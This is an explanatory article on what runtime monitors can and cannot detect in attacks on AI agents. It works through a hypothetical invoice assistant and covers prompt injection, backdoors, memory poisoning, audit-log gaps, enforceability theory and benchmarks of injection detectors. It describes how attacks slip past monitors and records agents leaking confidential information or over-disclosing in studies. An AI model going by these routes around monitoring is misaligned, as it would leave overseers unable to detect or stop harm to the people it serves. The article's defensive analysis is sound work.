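# What runtime monitoring can and cannot detect in attacks on AI systems

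## What a runtime monitor records, and three ways an attack can escape the record

Runtime monitoring means observing a computer system while it runs, and raising an alarm or stepping in when its activity looks dangerous. Since a workshop in 2001, computer scientists have used "runtime verification" for a strict form of it, in which one program checks the execution of another against a written rule. Security teams run looser checks on servers and networks. AI systems need such checks more than most software does, because a large language model can now work as an agent that chooses which programs to call, reads the results and continues, often with nobody looking at each step. People who want to steal from the system's owner or sabotage the system can attack it through anything it reads, its stored files and settings, or the model itself.

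A runtime monitor, however good, can detect an attack only if the attack leaves a distinctive trace in the record the monitor works from. The protection it gives therefore depends on how many attacks leave no such trace, and why.

### An assistant that pays invoices

An invented company uses an AI assistant to read documents from suppliers, keep notes on each supplier in a memory file, and pay invoices. The assistant runs on a model whose *weights*, billions of numbers set in training, determine what text it produces from the text it receives. The *prompt* is the text it receives, which consists of the company's standing instructions and whatever document the assistant is working on. The *memory* file carries notes from one day to the next. *Tools* are ordinary programs that run at the model's request. This assistant has one that opens documents, one that looks up a supplier in the company's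 register, and one that sends payments. The *configuration* sets which tools the assistant may use, who may use the assistant, how much it may pay without a person's approval, and where the logs go. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, describes agentic systems in similar terms and warns that every component gives attackers another way in.

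On an ordinary day, an invoice for €4,200 arrives. The software around the model copies the invoice into the prompt. The model requests a lookup of the supplier, and the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt. The model then requests a payment, giving an amount and an account number, and the payment tool contacts the bank. Finally, the assistant adds a line to its memory file. Each of these steps is a *runtime event*, something that happens while the system runs and that a sensor could record. The system's *state* is everything that persists between the steps, such as the weights, the configuration, the permissions and the memory file.

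An attacker might hide a sentence in the invoice so that the model treats it as an instruction and pays a different account. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

### Where the sensors sit

The company could put a sensor at several points along that path. A filter can examine the text going into and out of the model. A tool-call log records each request to a tool and the tool's response. Microsoft's documentation for Defender, its security software, lists three such points: the user's prompt, the tool request before it runs, and the tool's response. Defender makes a quick check at each point and does not follow the agent's process in between.

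Below the agent's software, sensors in the operating system and on the network record which programs start, which files change and which connections open. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither level is enough alone. Logging inside the agent's software captures what the model asked for, but it can miss activity started by a single shell command. The operating system's sensors record that activity but not the reason for it, so a compromised agent writing a harmful script produces the same entries as an uncompromised agent writing a useful one.

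AgentSight joins the two levels by intercepting the traffic between agent and model, recording system events, and linking them by three clues: which process started which, whether an action followed a model response within a fraction of a second, and whether a file name or address from the response appears in the action. In one staged attack, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. The tool captured 521 events and merged them into 37, from which a second language model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. This shows that a joined record can be enough to expose an injection, but a single staged attack cannot establish a detection rate. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% from the monitoring.

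Most agent logging is less complete. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how agents' logs are produced and analysed. Most of the logging methods it compares run inside the agent's own software. Some record from outside, at the boundary with tools or the operating system, and only a few do both. The logs often include inputs, outputs and timings, but much less often the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action. The invoice assistant's log could therefore show the amount and time of every payment but not the rule that allowed it.

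A monitor's *view* is the part of the system's activity that it receives, and it is often narrower than the log. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a design for monitoring agents in which each monitor receives its own selection of events and fields. A badly chosen selection can leave out evidence the monitor needs. Views can also be narrow on purpose. Microsoft 365's main audit log holds metadata about the use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but omits the text of the prompts, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. An analyst with only that log could tell when somebody used Copilot but could not check the prompts for an injected instruction.

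### Blocking an action, or reading about it later

Some monitors can stop an action, while others can only report it. Ferrando's design distinguishes events that a sensor only observes from events where the software holds the operation until the monitors return a verdict. If the payment tool waits for that verdict, a monitor can block a transfer before the money leaves the account. A monitor that reads the log an hour later can only alert the company, which would then have to contact the bank to try to reverse the transfer.

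Blocking monitors are already in commercial use. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, Defender checks each tool call and allows or blocks it before it runs, according to Microsoft (2026). Customers can also connect their own monitor, which receives the user's prompt and chat history, the tool's details and input values, and the identity of the agent and user. Microsoft gives this monitor one second to respond, which is too short for a check such as phoning the supplier. According to OpenAI's documentation for its agent toolkit, a check should block when starting the agent is too risky or expensive, and can run alongside the agent when speed matters more. The toolkit can also pause sensitive actions until a person approves them.

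Somebody also has to choose what happens when the monitor gives no verdict. If it crashes, a *fail-open* system lets payments through unchecked, while a *fail-closed* system stops them and leaves suppliers unpaid. Reading logs afterwards avoids this choice and leaves time to compare many runs, which may be the only way to notice a slow attack. However, the harm may already be done by the time anyone reads them.

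### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a monitor sorts attacks from ordinary work. The *true positive rate* is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate activity that raises one. Suppose the company tests its monitor on 10,000 genuine invoices and 20 staged attacks, with these invented results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
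|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Legitimate invoices | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%, but 100 of the 118 alarms are false. A monitor that blocks would delay payments to 100 honest suppliers, and one that only reports would leave someone to review and clear 100 harmless cases.

The table also depends on the company knowing which invoices were attacks, which it does because it staged them. In daily operation, an attack that raises no alarm looks like any other paid invoice, and nobody can count it as a miss until someone discovers it another way. A test set has a similar weakness. If the testers stage only attacks that leave a trace, the 90% applies only to those attacks.

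### A vendor's three classes

Ben Hirschberg, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, proposes sorting attacks into three classes by the evidence they leave instead of by where they enter (*Types of AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

*Point-detectable* attacks are visible in a single event. If the invoice assistant opens a connection to an address that no policy allows, that entry alone justifies an alarm, and ordinary security tools can raise it.

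*Sequence-detectable* attacks consist of events that are each normal on their own. For example, the assistant opens a supplier's document, reads the whole supplier register and sends an email. It does each of these every week, but perhaps never in that order within one minute. Detecting such an attack requires a model of the agent's usual behaviour (the order, scope and rate of its actions) and software that links the separate events into one chain. According to Hirschberg, most attacks on agents are of this type.

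In this scheme, *state-detectable* attacks produce nothing to observe at the moment of compromise. They include standing misconfigurations, such as a payment permission far broader than the job requires, and slow conditioning, in which an attacker shifts an agent's stored memory over many sessions until a routine request leads to a harmful action. Hirschberg claims that runtime detection cannot catch these attacks, "no matter how good it is", and assigns them to configuration reviews, pre-deployment checks, and rules about what may enter memory.

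Hirschberg gives no counts to support the view that the sequence class is the largest, and ARMO sells the behaviour models and event correlation that this class calls for. The admission that runtime detection has a blind spot seems more disinterested, since ARMO sells runtime detection, but the company also sells one of the article's remedies for the blind spot, a comparison between what an agent may reach and what it does reach. The article's Q&A also softens the claim that there is "nothing to observe" in these attacks, allowing that long-term monitoring for drift in behaviour can catch some memory poisoning before the harmful action. If some of these attacks are visible at runtime, that phrase must cover more than one situation.

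### Three meanings of "no observable event"

Suppose that before the company downloaded the model file, an attacker tampered with it to plant a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in an invoice. The tampering is an *absent event*. It took place on another machine before the assistant's first run, so no sensor on the assistant could have recorded it. To detect it, the company needs to check the file's origin or compare the file with a copy it has reason to trust. The trigger phrase does produce events when it arrives, and a monitor might still stop the payment that follows, but it would not detect the tampering.

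Suppose that a compromised tool changes a supplier's account number in the memory file, and that the company logs payments and document reads but not changes to that file. The change is an *unlogged event*. It happened during a monitored run on the company's own machine, so the company can fix the gap by adding a sensor that records changes to the file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that tools may act outside the system's monitoring boundary. Spreading a system over many machines and suppliers widens the gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the barriers to monitoring.

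Logs can also omit events that the vendor has documented as logged. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four types of administrative change that Microsoft documented as logged but that left no audit record when Datadog tested them in August 2025. The changes were to an agent's authentication, conversation logging, sharing and publication. Somebody with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off the recording of their conversations without leaving the security team a record of either change. Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, but Datadog then found that two of the four types were logged only intermittently. This was still happening in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reported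 a similar flaw, which Microsoft fixed in August 2025, that had let Microsoft 365 Copilot read files without an audit entry.

Datadog found its gap by deliberately making changes and checking the log for them a day later. Reading the log alone would not have exposed the gap, because a log with missing entries looks like the log of a quiet day. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) asks that monitoring data include a description of its coverage, so that users can tell whether a lack of entries means that nothing happened or that activity went unrecorded.

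In the last case, the attack goes undetected even though the log is complete. Suppose a supplier writes that it has changed banks, and the assistant pays the next invoice into the new account. Suppliers do change banks, and a forged letter would produce the same log entries as a genuine one: document opened, supplier looked up, €4,200 paid. The fraudulent payment is an *indistinguishable event*, which the monitor records in full but cannot distinguish from legitimate business. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes a similar hypothetical, in which an attacker who has compromised a minor tool uses a procurement agent's privileges to approve payments. No alert follows, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action in them.

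Recording different information might help the company here, though more entries of the same sort would not. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes that a log of tool calls cannot reveal injected parameters unless it records where the parameters came from. If the log showed that the account number came from a letter rather than the supplier register, the monitor could distinguish this payment from most others, but not from one that follows a genuine letter. Its view of those two payments would still be identical, and Ferrando proves that no monitor can give the right answer for both in that case. Blocking both would stop the fraud but also delay the honest supplier's payment. The company could instead phone the supplier on a number it already had, to get evidence from outside the record, or cap payments to new accounts to limit the loss from an undetected fraud.

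Hirschberg's state-detectable class mixes these situations. An overly wide permission may not appear in any of the assistant's runs, but an administrator granted it at some point, and an administrative log of the type Datadog tested could hold that event. Memory poisoning usually happens during runs, because the attacker's text has to reach the memory file. If nobody logs writes to the file, a new sensor would record them. If the writes are logged but read like ordinary notes, the company needs to know where each note came from or limit what a note can cause. "Never" is therefore right almost by definition when the event is absent from the runs. For the other attacks in the class, it is a prediction about sensors and views that experiments can test, and Hirschberg's article offers no measurements for it.

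## What can be decided from a single run

A *run* is one task from start to finish, such as handling one invoice. Even if the invoice company's monitor received a complete and accurate record of what the assistant does, some attacks would still get past it. One reason is logical, because a system can break certain rules without any single run showing it. The other is statistical, because attacks and ordinary work can produce the same records, and the more those records overlap, the fewer attacks a monitor can catch at a given false positive rate.

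### Rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. From this, Schneider derives three conditions that a rule must meet to be enforceable this way. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor has only one. Once a run has broken the rule, no later steps can bring it back into compliance, because the program might stop before taking them. And every breach must show after a finite number of steps, because otherwise the monitor would never have a point at which to stop the program.

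A rule that meets these conditions is a *safety property*. If a run violates it, it does so by some finite point, and nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which might stop a program from leaking what it has read. A *security automaton*, a small machine that tracks whether a run still complies, needs only two states for this rule. It starts in "no file read", where it accepts any step, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In that state it accepts every step except a send. If the program tries to send, the automaton has no transition for that step, so the monitor stops the program.

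The monitor has to store only one fact about the past, and it doesn't have to infer anyone's intentions. However, it stops the program even if the file held nothing secret and the message is harmless. Under this rule, the invoice assistant could open an invoice but could not then email the supplier a question about it.

More useful rules need a little more memory. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies Schneider's result to AI agents, using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. To enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, a monitor keeps a running total per recipient and day. To enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access, it records the withdrawal. Ray proves that if a gate must let every compliant run through unaltered, it can enforce exactly those safety properties for which its memory is enough to tell whether the run so far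 is acceptable.

Many of the rules people write for agents fit this description. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces rules about the order of tool calls, such as requiring a certain check before a certain action. In the evaluation of *Agentproof* (2026), a checker for agent workflows, small automata could monitor all 15 practical safety policies. That is encouraging, though people may tend to write down the rules that a monitor can check.

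No finite record can violate a rule that only requires something to happen eventually. In Ray's example, a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, and a missing confirmation could still arrive. The gate cannot reverse a payment once it has gone out, and blocking a payment beforehand may stop a run that would have complied.

Even for a safety property, the guarantee holds only under conditions that Schneider specifies. The monitor must be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor or its input. "Send" in the rule must also cover every way of sending. For an AI agent, that could include editing a shared document or making a request to a web address. If any route is not logged, the guarantee fails even when the automaton works correctly.

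### Violations a monitor can report but not prevent

Schneider noticed that a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties by stopping the program. For example, a rule might say that no user may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor can detect when a wait exceeds the limit, but stopping the program can't prevent the breach because time continues to pass.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Its first example is a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up time, but it can observe both and refuse logins until enough time has passed, so it can enforce the rule. The second example requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule,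 because the breach happens at a clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent. Just before that tick the run still complies, so the monitor has no grounds to stop it, and at the tick it can only report the breach.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold: every violation results from an action the monitor can prevent, a computer can decide whether the run so far could still continue in compliance, and a system that has not yet acted complies. Schneider had shown only what conditions an enforceable rule must meet, whereas meeting these three also guarantees that a suitable monitor exists.

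In the invoice assistant's case, the company can only observe the arrival of a document with a hidden instruction. It can prevent a payment if the payment tool waits for the monitor's verdict. As with the login rule, it can then respond to a suspicious document by refusing payments for a while. Basin and colleagues mention changes to users' permissions as another event that most monitors can observe but not control. A monitor inside the assistant could not block such a change, though it could become stricter afterwards.

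### Two permitted runs that together reveal a secret

Rules about secrets fail Schneider's first condition. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run contains only one value of the secret.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general form to rules, such as secrecy, that can depend on how one run compares with another. It describes a system by the set of all the runs it can produce. A *hyperproperty* is a condition on that whole set, whereas an ordinary property can be checked on each run separately. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is also a hyperproperty, since a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough.

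Removing some of a system's possible runs can break a hyperproperty, though it can never break a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the first two options are removed, the system always outputs the secret bit and so reveals it, even though every remaining run was possible before.

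*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that schedule meetings. A user lets an assistant tell colleagues when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same period is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so the assistant may make either offer. But a colleague who has learned the pattern can infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

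The rule that this assistant breaks applies to every pair of runs *t* and *t′*:

> if request(*t*) = request(*t′*) and free slots(*t*) = free slots(*t′*), then offer(*t*) = offer(*t′*).

Two finite runs are enough to show a violation, which makes the rule a *2-safety* property. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule. A run compared with itself always agrees, so any run taken alone complies. A monitor without false alarms cannot flag a compliant run, so it cannot flag any run. This holds however the monitor reaches its verdict, so a more capable model would not help.

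The theorem relies on a strict definition of a false alarm. If the assistant does signal interviews through its choice of slot, its user would probably welcome an alarm on the run that offered slot 11, even though that run complies when taken alone. A second theorem avoids this objection. It concerns two assistants, one that chooses between free slots by tossing a coin and another that chooses slot 11 whenever the user has an interview. Both can produce a record with the same request, the same free slots and an offer of slot 11. An alarm on that record would be false if the first assistant produced it, and the lack of an alarm would be a miss if the second did. Ferrando's proof about the two payments to a new account has the same form.

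Pandey and colleagues also ask how much it helps a monitor to see more. They define eight classes of violation in which an agent breaks a wider policy even though each of its actions passes a local check. They then define a series of monitors, each of which receives more information than the one before.

| Rung | What it adds to the monitor's view | Classes still undetected, of 8 |
|---|---|---:|
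| P0 | nothing beyond the current action | 8 |
| P1 | an estimate of what the user wants done | 7 |
| P2 | labels for information flow and purpose | 6 |
| P3 | where each piece of data came from | 5 |
| P4 | what the user has consented to, action by action | 4 |
| P5 | authority passed to others, and whether it is still valid | 3 |
| P5+ | running totals of what the agent has done and disclosed | 2 |
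| P6 | movements of data between separate domains | 1 |
| P7 | other runs of the same task | 0 |

The middle rungs depend on how Pandey and colleagues divided the violations, and a different list would give different counts. The last step does not depend on that division, because the theorem covers every monitor limited to one run. They placed six published defences for agents on the ladder by reading the designs, without running the software. Having a person approve each tool call caught none of the eight classes. The two strongest designs, which attach confidentiality labels to data and track those labels, reached P6, and none of the six defences compared one run with another.

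In an experiment with nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models detected leaks far more often when they could compare two runs. When they judged the scheduling runs one action at a time, eight models blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth intervened in three, and in one of 30 harmless trials. All nine blocked an openly suspicious transfer to an outsider in every trial, so they were not simply lenient. When they received both runs together, eight models flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. Every pair contained a leak, so the experiment did not measure how often the models would raise false alarms on pairs that differ for innocent reasons.

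The theorem establishes that a single-run monitor would miss a leak of this type, but the experiments do not show that such leaks are common in practice. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling episodes and found no leak, which puts the rate on that task below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had appeared to find one, but the signal came from a word that the software was counting, and the slots on offer were identical.

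### How overlap limits detection

The results so far concern monitors that make no mistakes. Real monitors make mistakes, so the company also needs to know how good an imperfect monitor could be.

Consider all the records that legitimate runs could produce in the monitor's view, each with its probability, and the same for attacks. Whatever a monitor does internally, it ends up raising an alarm on some set of records and not on the rest. Its true positive rate is the probability that an attack's record falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a legitimate record does. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of records. The alarm set is one such set, so its gap cannot exceed the largest one:

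> true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

The distance is 0 if attacks and legitimate runs produce every record equally often, and 1 if they have no records in common. A monitor that decides partly at random does no better, because it is a mixture of deterministic monitors.

If the distance is 0.1 and the company tolerates false alarms on 1% of legitimate invoices, no monitor with that view can detect more than 11% of attacks. The hypothetical monitor that caught 90% of staged attacks with a 1% false alarm rate would need a distance of at least 0.89 in its view.

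A monitor often cannot catch even 11% of the frauds at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose the view shows only whether a payment goes to a new account, which is true of 5% of genuine invoices and 15% of fraudulent ones, so the distance is 0.1. An alarm on every new account catches 15% of the frauds at a false positive rate of 5%. To lower that rate to 1%, the company could check one new account in five at random, but it would then catch only 3% of the frauds. It could reach the 11% ceiling if the view instead showed a warning sign present in 1% of genuine invoices and 11% of fraudulent ones.

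Ray gives the exact limit for each false positive rate, which follows from a classical result in statistics. The best possible monitor ranks records by how many times more probable they are in an attack than in legitimate work, then raises alarms from the top of the list until it reaches the allowed false positive rate. No other rule or combination of monitors does better with the same information. More detailed information can improve the limit and never makes it worse.

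Nobody knows these probabilities in operation, and the attacker can change them. An attacker who learns that new accounts trigger an alarm may look for a way to use an old one, which shrinks the distance. The same problem arises with file changes, where malicious and legitimate writes overlap. Ray adds that blocking can alter what an agent does next. An agent that cannot make one payment may try another, so a trade-off measured on recorded runs may not hold once the monitor starts blocking actions.

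### Language models measured against the limit

A monitor can miss an attack because the record contains no evidence of it, or because the monitor uses the evidence poorly. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates these two causes with a test in which the distance is known.

In the test, an assistant serves several customers from shared computers. When a customer asks for a personal detail, such as their delivery address, the assistant gives either the correct value or somebody else's. The monitor reads the question and answer and decides whether to block the answer. For each detail, Xu prepared four equally plausible values, drew two at random, and chose which was the customer's own by coin flip. Correct and leaked answers therefore have the same distribution, and the distance between their distributions is exactly 0. To raise the distance, Xu took some of the leaked values from a different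 field, such as a blood group given as the delivery address. If a share λ of leaks are of this type, the distance is λ.

Xu scores monitors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean answers they pass. Chance is 50%, and the bound above becomes ½ + ½ × distance. At distance 0, nine language models scored at chance, the best any monitor could do. At distance 1, where every leak was a value of the wrong type, they averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. About 20 lines of ordinary code that checked whether the value belonged to the field scored 100%.

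Xu removed most of that shortfall by adding one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested with and without this sentence, the average at distance 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The average at distance 0 necessarily stayed at chance.

The models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which were no longer recent when Xu published. Newer models may well do better at distance 1, but none can do better at distance 0. Xu found no relation between a model's capability and how far it fell short of the limit, but with nine models, only a strong relation would have been detectable.

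Two sets of records can be wrongly judged indistinguishable, as happened with the first version of Xu's test. Xu wrote its values by hand, and the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by flagging large values. Two frontier models had still certified all 40 scenarios as undecidable from one run. Repairing the test overturned three of Xu's earlier findings. A company that judges its own records by eye could also miss a real difference or see one that isn't there.

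### Running the task a second time

If the evidence lies in a comparison between two runs, the monitor can try to obtain the second run. Xu repeated the customer's request, changing only the other customers' data. If the answer changes, it depended on data that should not have affected it. Xu tested the monitor with and without an explicit rule for comparing the two answers. To avoid the expense of a second run, Xu also asked models to imagine that run and apply the rule to the imagined answer.

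| Evidence given to the model | Balanced accuracy without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Having the models imagine the second run did not help. The imagined answer matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four values, because the models mostly repeated the answer they had already seen. A real second run raised accuracy, but the models also needed the rule to use it well. The pattern held when Xu took the records from production server code with a real flaw that mixed customers' data, where a second run with a rule gave 92.6% accuracy. The method worked less well for detecting whether a model's verdict follows the opinion that the user expressed. Accuracy on that task averaged 83.9% but ranged from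 chance to 100% across models, so the method needs testing separately for each model and use.

Repeating the request more often improves detection. With two replays, a leak stays hidden if both draw the same one of the four values, which happens a quarter of the time. A perfect comparison therefore catches 75% of leaks and passes every clean answer, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. Four replays raise this to 99.2%. Xu's models came within a percentage point of both figures, even though the assistant reworded its answers between replays.

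They managed this because they had instructions to compare only the value the customer had asked for. Someone has to choose that focus in advance, and a narrow focus misses leaks while a broad one raises false alarms. Xu added a second detail to the answers, mentioned in passing, that could also leak. Models that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value and raised false alarms on 0.9% of clean answers, but missed 98.6% of leaks in the second detail. Models told to flag any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the second detail, but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

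If each detail of an answer changes harmlessly between runs with probability *q*, a monitor that compares *s* details raises a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*. When *q* is 10%, the false alarm rate is 10% for one detail and 65% for ten. The main way to reduce false alarms is to lower *q* by comparing each field's meaning instead of its wording.

A leak is even harder to detect when the other customer's data only changes the probability of an answer, because no finite number of replays gives certainty. If the probability changes by ε, the number of replays needed grows as 1/ε², so a change of ten percentage points takes on the order of a hundred replays under each condition.

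For some rules, a monitor cannot decide whether a system complies, however many runs it observes. For example, a company might require that every run involving secret data look, from outside, like some run that began without any. A monitor that has found no match for a run cannot raise an alarm, because a later run might match it. It cannot declare the system safe either, because a later run might have no match. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) addresses this with a *generator*, a function written in advance that constructs the runs for comparison. The monitor can raise false alarms if the generator leaves out runs that could count as a match, and it can miss violations if the generator includes runs that the real system could never produce.

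For a second run, the company also needs a way to repeat the task without repeating its effects. The invoice assistant would need a copy of its environment that doesn't send real payments. Even then, rerunning the invoice without the letter about the new bank account would show only that the letter changed where the assistant sent the money, not whether the supplier wrote the letter.

### A wider view, or more false alarms

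Sometimes the evidence a monitor needs is in the same run, but the monitor does not receive it. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that looked only at the order of an agent's operations. An agent tricked into sending stored data to an attacker reads from memory and then sends a message, as does an agent that looks up a deadline and emails its team. The detector raised false alarms on up to 57.6% of harmless sessions in one test setting. The two cases differ in the recipient's address, which the detector excluded by design. A monitor that received the address could tell them apart, unless the attacker can collect the data through an address the agent normally uses.

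Pandey and colleagues used a calendar task to measure the benefit of monitoring a run as a whole rather than one action at a time. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent built on the model Qwen3-30B disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was permissible on its own. With a monitor that checked each action against the task's purpose, 20 runs still exceeded the agreed total. With a monitor that kept a running total, none did, and it blocked none of 120 harmless runs. The running total works because the whole violation occurs within one run, which an attacker can avoid by splitting the work across several agents.

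The remaining option is to enforce a stricter rule than the one the company cares about and accept false alarms. Schneider points out that monitors claimed to prevent information flow already do this. A monitor could block every message that the scheduling assistant sends after reading the reason for an appointment. This rule is a safety property and would stop the leak, but it would also stop most of the scheduling. Tracking labels on data is less restrictive. It catches the assistant copying the word "interview" into an email, but not the choice of slot 11, because no labelled data reaches the message.

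A company can set the balance statistically by choosing the alarm threshold from a sample of known violations so that the expected share of misses stays under a limit. Ray shows that this gives a valid guarantee even when the monitor is unreliable, but sometimes the only threshold that meets the limit blocks everything. The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the sample, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make them different. For the calendar, Pandey and colleagues suggest generating the proposal from the free and busy times alone. This prevents the leak through the assistant's design, without relying on a monitor to detect it.

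## What deployed detectors catch, and what their false alarms cost

Many attacks on AI systems leave distinctive signs, and existing detectors catch a large share of these attacks in tests. Some detectors check one event at a time, using a fixed rule or a trained classifier. Others examine a *trace*, the ordered record of a run, and compare it with a written policy or a statistical model of normal behaviour. Still others ask a language model whether an action is acceptable. Each type has different weaknesses, and all can raise false alarms that someone has to handle.

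### Checks on a single event

The simplest detector compares an event with a fixed list and reports whether it matches. The invoice company could flag any payment above €50,000, or any connection to an address that isn't on an approved list. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calls this *signature detection*. It catches known attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones, so somebody has to keep the list up to date.

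A fixed rule also fails when the same event is suspicious in one business and routine in another. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) tested a keyword filter that blocks any tool call containing payment details, dates of birth, government ID numbers or health data. On a shopping assistant, the filter stopped every attempt to make the agent collect too much personal data and blocked no harmless conversations. On an assistant that opens bank accounts, it blocked 98% to 100% of harmless conversations, because a bank has to collect those details.

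Prompt injections can use almost any wording, so developers train small classifiers to recognise them. A classifier scores how closely a piece of text, such as a web page or a tool's response, resembles an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software drops the text or stops the task.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of these classifiers on two sets of agent tasks: AgentDojo, which includes office, travel and banking work, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task to get responses that were certain to be harmless, then planted attack text in the data and replayed the same calls. A third test used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with inserted attacks. The table shows six of the fifteen classifiers. For the last three columns, Liu set each threshold so that 1% of harmless texts raised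 an alarm.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo responses flagged at the default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
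| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The best detectors catch most injections in both sets of agent tasks and raise very few false alarms. But a company that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack on AgentDojo.

Liu traced PIGuard's BIPIA score to its training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA texts. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those 53 appeared inside tool responses, PIGuard caught 52.1% of them, compared with 55.8% of the instructions that were not in its training data. Training on an attack's wording did not improve detection when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Liu found no attack text shared by Horizon-Labs' training data and the benchmarks, but that training data did contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

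These detection rates are upper bounds. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would get more past it. Liu also chose each threshold using the test data, which a company could not do in advance. Some attack goals are also hard for most detectors to catch. When a BIPIA injection asked for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request, PIGuard caught 93% of cases, but no other detector caught more than 39%.

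Detectors can flag plainly harmless text. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a tool's message that a password had been updated. Its false positive rate on AgentDojo was 29.5%, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, since one flagged response is enough to stop a task. Detectors also flag harmless documents that an assistant retrieves to answer questions. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69% of harmless texts, because manuals and how-to guides, like attacks, contain many instructions.

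Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but can make it miss most attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that a detector caught 36.9% of BIPIA attacks when it was adjusted to flag only about 5% of harmless texts chosen to resemble attacks.

### Written policies over a whole trace

Researchers have studied tool misuse much less than malicious text. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with attacks on what an agent reads, and 4.7% with attacks on what it does, including tool misuse.

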